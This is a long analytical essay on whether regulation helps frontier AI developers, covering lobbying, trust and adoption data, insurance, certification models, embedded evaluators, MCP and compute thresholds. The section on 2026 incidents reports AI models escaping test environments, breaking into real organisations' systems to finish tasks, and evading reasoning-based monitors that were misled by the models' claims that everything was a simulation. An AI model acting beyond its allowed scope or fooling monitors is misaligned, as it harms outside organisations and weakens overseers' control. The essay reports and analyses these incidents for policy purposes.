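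Like any voluntary pact, an agreement among developers is weak because a company that stays out or quits can race ahead while the others wait. Amodei's plan for legislation handles this problem better, at least inside the United States, but it needs a Congress willing to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Trump may still resist.

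### Resistance, then support on conditions?

OpenAI's record is the closest to the older pattern. It fought SB 1047, including the bill's audits, in 2024, asked for easier terms under SB 53 in 2025, and by September 2026 wanted SB 53 toughened and supported federal audits. In the meantime, several states had passed laws and a summer of security incidents had alarmed the public. Chicago's meatpackers made a similar shift in 1906, after a scandal had made a stricter law almost certain.

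We can't tell from the order of events why OpenAI changed its position. Its models had also become much more capable, so a company sincerely worried about safety would have made the same change at the same time. Anthropic's behaviour is more informative. It opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, and it gave money to supporters of safeguards two months after Trump had ordered his government to attack state laws. New rules did not look inevitable then, which suggests that Anthropic wanted some regulation for its own reasons. Those could include the hope that rules would burden its rivals more.

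Most of the older industries resisted regulation at first and supported it later, but Altman asked for licensing before American lawmakers had proposed much. Asking for regulation in general was easy for OpenAI, but it strongly opposed the first state bill. The airlines that asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s are a closer match to OpenAI than the meatpackers are, and they too asked for things that suited them, such as publicly funded lighted airways.

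Frontier developers have also lost less in fights over regulation than the older industries did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York weakened the RAISE Act before it became law, and SB 53 largely requires what the biggest companies were already doing. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a strict law that developers tried to soften and now have to obey, but its enforcement began only four months ago. In the United States, the audits and blocking powers that OpenAI and Anthropic say they support are still proposals.

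In 1906 the big meatpackers did not object to more inspectors as long as taxpayers paid for them. In the AI debate, the recurring condition is that a federal law should replace the states' laws. Anthropic's draft contained this condition, and so does the FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI supports. Accepting it could still benefit the public if the federal law is stronger than the laws it replaces and regulators can update it as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would at least set standards for auditors, which Anthropic's draft would not.

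## Would regulation raise trust in frontier AI and demand for it?

Supporters of AI regulation often argue that it would help developers by making people trust their products. Emilia Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, says an agency like the FDA could build public trust in AI, and credits the FDA with much of the American drug industry's success. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) calls regulation in medicine, food and transport "an enabler of innovation". Neither measures the effect. Drug makers launched fewer new drugs after the 1962 drug law.

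The argument holds for AI only if some buyers avoid it, or use it less than they could, because they can't judge its quality, and if a rule would persuade them to use it more.

### Who is holding back?

More than a billion people use AI, so consumers as a whole are not waiting for regulation. Businesses have been slower to adopt it, though how much slower depends on the survey. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent had in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the unweighted figure had reached 25 percent by late 2026.

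Executives report much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent of their firms used AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share was 88 percent. The Census figure is lower partly because it gives a five-person plumbing company the same weight as a bank. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites an estimate that 78 percent of the American labour force works for a firm that has adopted AI.

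Most of those workers use it lightly. In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Developers charge business customers largely by use or by user, so light use also reduces developers' sales.

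Distrust explains a fairly small part of why firms don't plan to use AI. A Census supplement asked such firms for their reasons. In North Carolina, which closely tracks the nation, 63 percent said AI did not apply to their business, 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge, 22 percent cited privacy or security, and 7 percent cited cost, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. The NC Department of Commerce reports that another 13 percent thought the technology was not mature enough.

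About 56 percent of American firms had no plans to use AI, and those among them that were worried about privacy or security made up roughly 12 percent of all firms. Reassurance would probably win over fewer than that, since firms could give several reasons for not using AI and many of the worried ones may have had no use for it anyway. But the 12 percent leaves out the 22 percent of firms that were undecided, and existing customers who would use AI more if reassured.

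European figures show a similar pattern. Only 11 percent of EU firms had considered AI but not adopted it. Of these, 54 percent cited unclear legal consequences and 53 percent cited data protection, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which compiled the figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Each concern was therefore holding back about 6 percent of all firms. Lack of expertise was the most common reason these firms gave. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that firms most often cited having no identified need for AI or too few skills.

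A rule could also increase legal uncertainty. The share of these EU firms citing this uncertainty rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, as the first parts of the AI Act took effect, and the share citing data protection rose by four percentage points. Firms with fewer doubts may have adopted AI and left the group, but there is no sign in the figures that the law was reassuring the rest.

### Buyers who can check and buyers who cannot

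People can use a product they distrust if its mistakes are easy to find. Programmers, for example, can test AI's work by running the code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, although more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent).

Even programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to doubt any survey of how useful people find AI.

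Patients, courts, banks and public bodies find it harder to judge whether AI is reliable, because a wrong diagnosis or a bad loan may not come to light for years. Yet finance does not lag in adoption, as it should if buyers like these were waiting for outside assurance. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use AI, and Gallup reports that 29 percent of finance employees use it daily, the highest share after technology. Banks are used to supervision and have their own staff for checking models, so they may need a new regulator less than smaller buyers do.

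In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 physicians, 66 percent said they used AI in 2024, up from 38 percent the year before. In the same survey, 47 percent ranked more oversight as the most important regulatory step for increasing their trust in AI tools. Many doctors were using AI before they had the oversight they wanted, though often for paperwork, where they can catch errors. They may be holding back from using it for diagnosis.

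Lawyers have been less careful. Since 2023, courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

American federal agencies generally can't use a cloud service until it passes a security review called FedRAMP, so a developer without that clearance loses sales. The review covers data security but does little to check whether a model's answers are right.

Medical devices suggest that certification alone does not create wide demand. The FDA had authorised about 500 devices that use AI by 2023. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* that only two uses, assessing heart disease and screening for diabetic eye disease, had produced more than 10,000 insurance claims each. Devices need authorisation to be sold, but hospitals also need someone to pay for them and a reason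 to change their own practices.

### What insurers will not cover

Insurers assess risk for a living, so their reluctance to cover AI is probably the best evidence that outsiders struggle to judge it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

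An insurance exclusion for AI can reduce demand even among buyers who trust the product, because a hospital with such a policy has to bear any AI-related losses itself. A safety standard that insurers accepted could bring in those customers. But insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, and certifying each hospital's system would not remove that risk.

Private companies have also begun to offer a remedy. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first, as the Hartford insurer did with factory boilers. If such policies spread, compulsory certification would do less to raise trust and demand.

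The effect on demand so far looks small. Business use of AI in the United States rose about 40 percent during 2026, while the exclusions were available and after a summer of security incidents. Lichtenberg reports that adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

### Do labels and laws change what people do?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports that a certification label increased people's stated trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, and more so when the stakes were high. The study drew on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others, chosen to match the census. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy but did less for worries about whether the system worked well, which is where patients and courts most need help.

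The participants were responding to descriptions of AI systems, and none of them had to pay for one. The Los Angeles hygiene grades are better evidence about labels because Jin and Leslie could measure what diners spent. No comparable study of AI purchases exists.

More people use AI than are willing to trust it. In 2024–25 Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 66 percent used AI regularly, 46 percent were willing to trust it, and 70 percent thought it needed regulation. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared, trust in AI had fallen as its use grew.

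Trust was also lower in advanced economies, where 39 percent were willing to trust AI, than in emerging ones, where 57 percent were. Advanced economies generally have stronger regulators, so strong institutions alone evidently don't produce trust in AI.

Some people decline to use AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Gallup asked employees who never used the AI their employer provided why not, and let them give more than one reason. Forty-six percent preferred their current way of working, 43 percent were ethically opposed to AI, and 43 percent cited privacy, security and compliance. A regulator could plausibly help only with the last of these.

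### Europe and the United States

The EU has a broad AI law and the United States does not, so comparing the two might reveal an effect on trust. In 2025, 20 percent of EU firms used AI (Cyprus Mail, 2025), up from 7.7 percent in 2021 (European Data Portal). The American figure is 18 percent, but the EU figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less, so Europe is probably behind.

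The difference is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, too late to change that year's figures much. Adoption also varied about eightfold within the EU, from 42 percent in Denmark to 5.2 percent in Romania, under the same law. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes the EU's lag more to scarce capital and skills than to regulation.

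Britain has no general AI law, and about 35 percent of its firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. That is well above the EU's 2025 average but below Denmark's figure, though the surveys differ in date and wording. These comparisons don't support the claim that the EU's law has increased demand, and they are only slightly better evidence that the law has reduced it.

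### When would trust be warranted?

A rule that persuaded people to trust unsafe AI would help developers only until the first bad failure. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when trust would be deserved. In the model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for proper enforcement. People in each group tend to copy whoever is doing better, so more successful choices spread.

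In the basic version of the model, a regulator that enforces the rules has higher costs than a lax one but the same income, so enforcement disappears however large the fines are. Developers then stop paying for safety because nobody will catch them. Users still adopt AI if the unsafe product benefits them on balance, and avoid it if it does them net harm. Everyday chatbot use looks more like the first case, which may be why a billion people started using chatbots without waiting for regulation.

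Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only partly. Once developers act safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they relax and unsafe products return.

A better solution is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when the regulator enforces the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator earns 4 when users adopt AI and spends 0.5 on enforcement, which leaves it with 3.5. A lax regulator earns nothing because users stay away. A developer facing strict enforcement spends 0.5 on safety to avoid a penalty of 1.5. But if enforcement costs 5, even a regulator that users trust loses 1 by enforcing the rules, and the arrangement fails. Users who insist on a good regulator may then miss out on AI that was worth using.

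That condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing these systems takes expensive computers and scarce experts, and that regulators must compete with developers for those experts. Their model leaves out competition between developers and the option of moving to a more lenient country, and its numbers are illustrative.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier model by letting users check whether a product is safe, and defines trust as checking less often. Users deal with the same developer for ten rounds, and those who check stop using a product once they find it unsafe. A developer earns 4 each time someone uses its product, and safety costs it 0.5. The table shows its average profit per round.

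| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, penalty of 0.1 | Unsafe developer, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users never check | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Users check every time | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.3 |

If users check whether products are safe, developers have a strong reason to be safe even when the penalty is tiny, because an unsafe developer loses its customers after the first round. If users never check, developers are safe only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In simulations with the small penalty, developers stayed safe when the cost of checking was low. A moderate cost led to repeated cycles of trust and betrayal, and a very high cost ended with unsafe products that nobody used.

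The model suggests that regulation would add little for programmers, who can easily check AI output, and much more for patients and courts. The size of penalties also matters in the model. California's maximum fine is probably less than a large developer would save by skipping serious safety work, while the EU's could well exceed those savings.

### Does any AI regulator have the standing?

In both models trust depends on what users can observe, and the FDA earned its reputation through decades of visible decisions. No AI regulator has had that long. The European Commission has the strongest powers, but it has had them for only four months. Britain's AI Security Institute has built technical expertise by testing leading models, but it can't block a release or order a developer to take part. The American federal institute also started with voluntary testing, and New York's new office hasn't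 started work.

Public confidence in AI regulators is also divided. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own government to do so and 47 percent did not.

Public opinion may not be the right measure, however. Hospitals, banks and their insurers will probably decide much of the demand for AI in the uses that are hardest to check, as doctors and insurers did for medicines. If a large insurer dropped its exclusion of AI-related losses for systems that a particular regulator had approved, that would be better evidence of the regulator's credibility than a poll.

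## Could regulation spare AI developers a shared disaster?

Certification seems unlikely to win AI developers many new customers soon. A rule could still benefit them if it prevented an accident that would drive customers away from all of them. This would require that one developer's failure hurt the others and that the rule make such failures less likely. Several developers had similar accidents within a few months in 2026, which gives some evidence on both points.

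### Models that broke out of their tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, usually by having it attack a fictional company on an isolated network. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In October OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its models might have reached their systems too (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

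The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. In the case that did the most damage, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

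Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

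In July, Anthropic thought its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers found that the models tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real and would take harmful actions to finish a task. The researchers found no hidden goals or attempts to conceal anything. The change matters for regulation because a developer can correct a setup error by cutting the internet connection, but a tendency in the model could reappear elsewhere. Anthropic thinks that is unlikely in ordinary use.

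### Did customers leave?

There is little sign that the incidents reduced AI sales. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter of its first disclosures, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That was about 47 percent more than in the previous quarter, when revenue had grown about 144 percent. The incidents may have cost Anthropic some sales, but hardly any company could keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. American businesses' use of AI also kept rising. Nobody knows what sales would have been without the incidents, but they did not fall as sales of bagged spinach did.

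Share prices are weaker evidence here than they were for the disclosure laws. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earn most of their money from advertising. If a tenth of such a company's value came from AI models, and an incident cut that part by 5 percent, its shares would fall by 0.5 percent, which is less than many ordinary daily movements. AI shares fell steeply in November, but Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the construction of data centres.

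Economists have measured this kind of spillover in other industries. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that the shares of other American chemical companies fell too, but fell less at companies that had already published more about their environmental record. Investors probably worried more about stricter rules for all chemical companies than about lost customers.

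### Governments react to the whole industry

The clearest consequences for AI developers have also come from governments. In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of how their models are used. It had decided that the companies' voluntary publications were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales.

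It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers raised this objection in October. According to Faisal, the Commission replied that the exemption no longer applies once a test affects people outside the laboratory. California's law probably doesn't cover the incidents, because it defines a reportable incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the developers reported no injuries.

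The public therefore learned about Anthropic's break-ins because the company chose to search its records and publish what it found. A developer that does this risks a European investigation that it could probably avoid by never looking. This is the same problem as in the ten-firm example, where outsiders did better than the firms that paid for safety. A law requiring every developer to search its records and report break-ins would solve it at a fairly low cost.

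The incidents also led to new limits on testing. Britain's institute no longer gives models internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tighter monitoring and new conditions that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without safeguards. In October the company found that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by the US government. It then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Testing without the internet is safer but less realistic, so developers may learn less about how a model will behave once people are using it.

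### The failure of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Families sued the company over the deaths of underage users. Once valued at more than $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval.

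The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the bankruptcy. The company's founders left for Google in 2024, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which probably drove away a good part of its audience.

Most of the commercial damage seems to have stayed with Character.AI, since other developers' chatbots kept gaining users. In August 2025 parents sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, but that case concerned ChatGPT's own conversations with him, so it was a separate failure. Regulators, however, treated the companies as a group. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. California passed a law on such chatbots the next month.

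Customers can easily tell a companion app for teenagers from a tool for writing code. The break-ins are a better candidate for shared damage because at least four leading developers had them. But the fact that so many developers were hit may also be why customers stayed. Shoppers who gave up spinach could buy lettuce, but a business worried about Claude had no obvious reason to think ChatGPT or Gemini was safer.

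### Would inspections have caught the problem?

Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release checks that its models would behave this badly. Its first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed some records. Staff came across these in August while gathering files for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. This is modest evidence that outside inspection helps, since preparing for a review led the company to a break-in it had overlooked.

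Inspectors also have to look at the right time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound. An agency that approved AI models as the FDA approves medicines would have had the same limitation, as does the US government's access to new models 30 days before release.

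An inspector who relies on a model's own explanations can also be misled. When Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on its records of the break-ins, those that blocked harmful actions as they happened were reliable. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the break-in that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning contained repeated statements that everything was a simulation. In a simulated repeat of that case, newer models took the harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the original model.

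METR has also reviewed Anthropic's broader safety case. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without its knowledge. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

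AI systems' limited ability is a poor long-term protection, since developers are trying to make them more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar judgement about AI systems that speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

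### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems much like that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made agreements in November covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These assessors can watch a model during development, which answers Apollo's objection, but the companies keep some control over what the assessors publish.

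| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the developer can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Could redact private information; removed most of the key evidence |
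| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever their agreed scope covers | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The November assessment shows how much a right to redact can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of it.

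In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR's word is not enough. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR's criticisms of the risk report suggest that METR can be frank, but it still has no power to stop anything.

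INPO, the reactor owners' safety body, likewise had a government regulator behind it that could shut down a plant. Government inspectors could also see an AI developer's secrets without publishing them and act on what they found. In America, the assessors inside AI companies have no such regulator to turn to.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what assessors should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a damaging finding could hurt its own business.

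### Who would bear the cost of a disaster

A steamboat owner lost the boat when it exploded, but most of the cost of an extreme AI accident would fall on people who had no part in the business. Suppose an accident would cost the public 2,000 units and developers 100, and a rule costing developers 2 a year cuts its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Developers save 0.5 a year on average and pay 2, so they are right to say that the rule loses them money. The public saves 10 a year on average. The developers' savings are less than a twentieth of the total benefit, and a government that considered only whether the rule saved developers more than it cost them would reject it.

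Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. A 1957 American law caps what reactor owners owe. They note that the cap limits the compensation but not the harm, yet they still suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. This would encourage developers to get certified, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent losses, because they would bear a smaller share of them. A cap would therefore make sense only if the certification were strict.

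Rules in one country may also miss the developer that causes the accident. Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in early December the best model anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public models from closed developers. The EU's law applies to foreign companies that sell there, but no regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. An accident with such a model could frighten the customers of American developers that had obeyed every rule, just as Fukushima stalled plans for American reactors.

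Supporters of rules for the few leading companies can reply that such rules would still cover most of the near-term risk. These companies have stronger models than any they have released, and they use them internally first. The break-ins at Anthropic happened during tests before release, and a rule on its laboratories could apply to those tests. If models are safe now mainly because their abilities are limited, the most capable ones will lose that protection first. The proposals for pacing AI development also start with these companies.

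This reply is convincing for accidents inside the leading companies but weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can wait for a downloadable model to catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity. A rule that applied only to the leaders would give everyone else about that long to repair their defences.

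## Would common standards help AI developers, and which ones would gain?

AI developers can set common standards for how their products connect, or for what makes a model safe enough to build and sell. They agreed on much of the first in about a year, without any government order, but they still disagree about what to measure for safety.

### How rivals came to share a protocol

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar, a database or a code repository. Each AI application used to need its own connector for each of these tools, so 5 applications and 1,000 tools would require 5,000 connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace these connectors. The owner of a tool runs a small program, called a server, that lists what the tool can do in a standard format. The AI application shows this list to the model, passes the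 model's requests to the server and returns the results. Each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once, so the same example requires 1,005 implementations instead of 5,000 connectors.

OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by its rival Anthropic, in March 2025, and Google followed within weeks. That December, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund inside the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which looks after open software (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol*). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support it. The fund also took over projects from OpenAI and Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to The Stack, eight companies paid $350,000 each for influence over its strategy and budget. Another 97 members have since joined.

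*Anthropic Donates Model Context Protocol to Agentic AI Foundation Under Linux Foundation* cites company figures of more than 97 million monthly downloads for MCP's software kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is better evidence of the protocol's success, because a competitor, Anthropic, wrote it.

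Unlike IBM and Digital in the 1980s, AI developers had few proprietary standards to protect in 2025. OpenAI had already closed its own plug-in scheme, and every new tool that supported MCP made all the companies' agents more useful.

A business that has built its tools around MCP can replace Claude with ChatGPT, or with a model it downloads for free, and keep the tools. Nobody has measured MCP's effects on the market, but the protocol probably enlarges it while making it easier for customers to leave a developer, much as IBM's open design did for personal computers.

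If Washington had mandated a protocol in 2024, it would have had to guess which one would win, and it had guessed wrongly with OSI. A regulator could be more useful when a company refuses to connect. In November 2025 Amazon sued a start-up whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon has reason to worry about faulty agents, but it also sells advertising that an agent would ignore and has its own shopping assistant. AT&T had similarly mixed motives when it told the FCC that outside equipment would harm its network.

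### Many safety rules, few shared tests

Illinois has now joined California and New York in passing its own law on frontier AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

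The conflict between state laws is smaller than it sounds. A developer can meet every state's deadline for incident reports by meeting the shortest one, and one safety framework can probably satisfy several states. Compliance would cost more if states began to require different tests, which they may. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

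The EU passed its AI Act before the technical standards for complying with it were ready. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to make them suitably accurate and secure. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. EU lawmakers then postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

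Without a standard, each company has to pay lawyers to decide what "suitably accurate" means. Large companies can afford this more easily, so small companies would have suffered most from the missing standards if the duties had taken effect on time. The code of practice has filled the same gap for general-purpose models, which is one reason most leading developers signed it.

Mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts tests that another has already accepted, would save more. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run such a system for chemical safety tests since 1981 and estimates that it saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year. AI has only limited forms of mutual recognition. SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, but OpenAI's request to count the EU code as compliance is much broader.

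Mutual recognition of test results works only if the tests are about equally strict. If they aren't, developers will go to the most lenient tester, as steamboat captains did under the 1838 law. Chemists had agreed on methods for measuring toxicity before governments agreed to accept one another's results, but AI evaluators don't yet have equivalent methods.

### Thresholds that drift

A safety rule also has to state which models it covers, and most laws do this by counting the operations (single calculations) used in training. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds matched when a billion billion operations cost $1.

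That match would not have lasted, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The table combines that rate with an assumption that the price of computing halves every two years.

| Years after the bill | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Operations needed to match the original threshold model | Cost of matching it |
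|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $6 million |
| 4 | $25 million | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $0.4 million |

After two years, a developer could have used almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations without spending $100 million, so the bill would not have covered the model. The bill let a state agency revise the operations threshold from 2027 but fixed the dollar threshold apart from inflation, so the agency could have narrowed the law's reach but not widened it. Meanwhile, a $6 million model would have been as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024.

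Recent disclosures suggest that the real drift was at least this fast. In February 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). The model would have met neither of SB 1047's tests. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year also used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the state of the art.

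SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, without the dollar test. Anthropic is presumably still covered, since its most powerful models may well exceed the threshold. But the law requires a published report only for each new model above it, so it may not require one for most of the 2026 Claude models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could skip them for models below the threshold.

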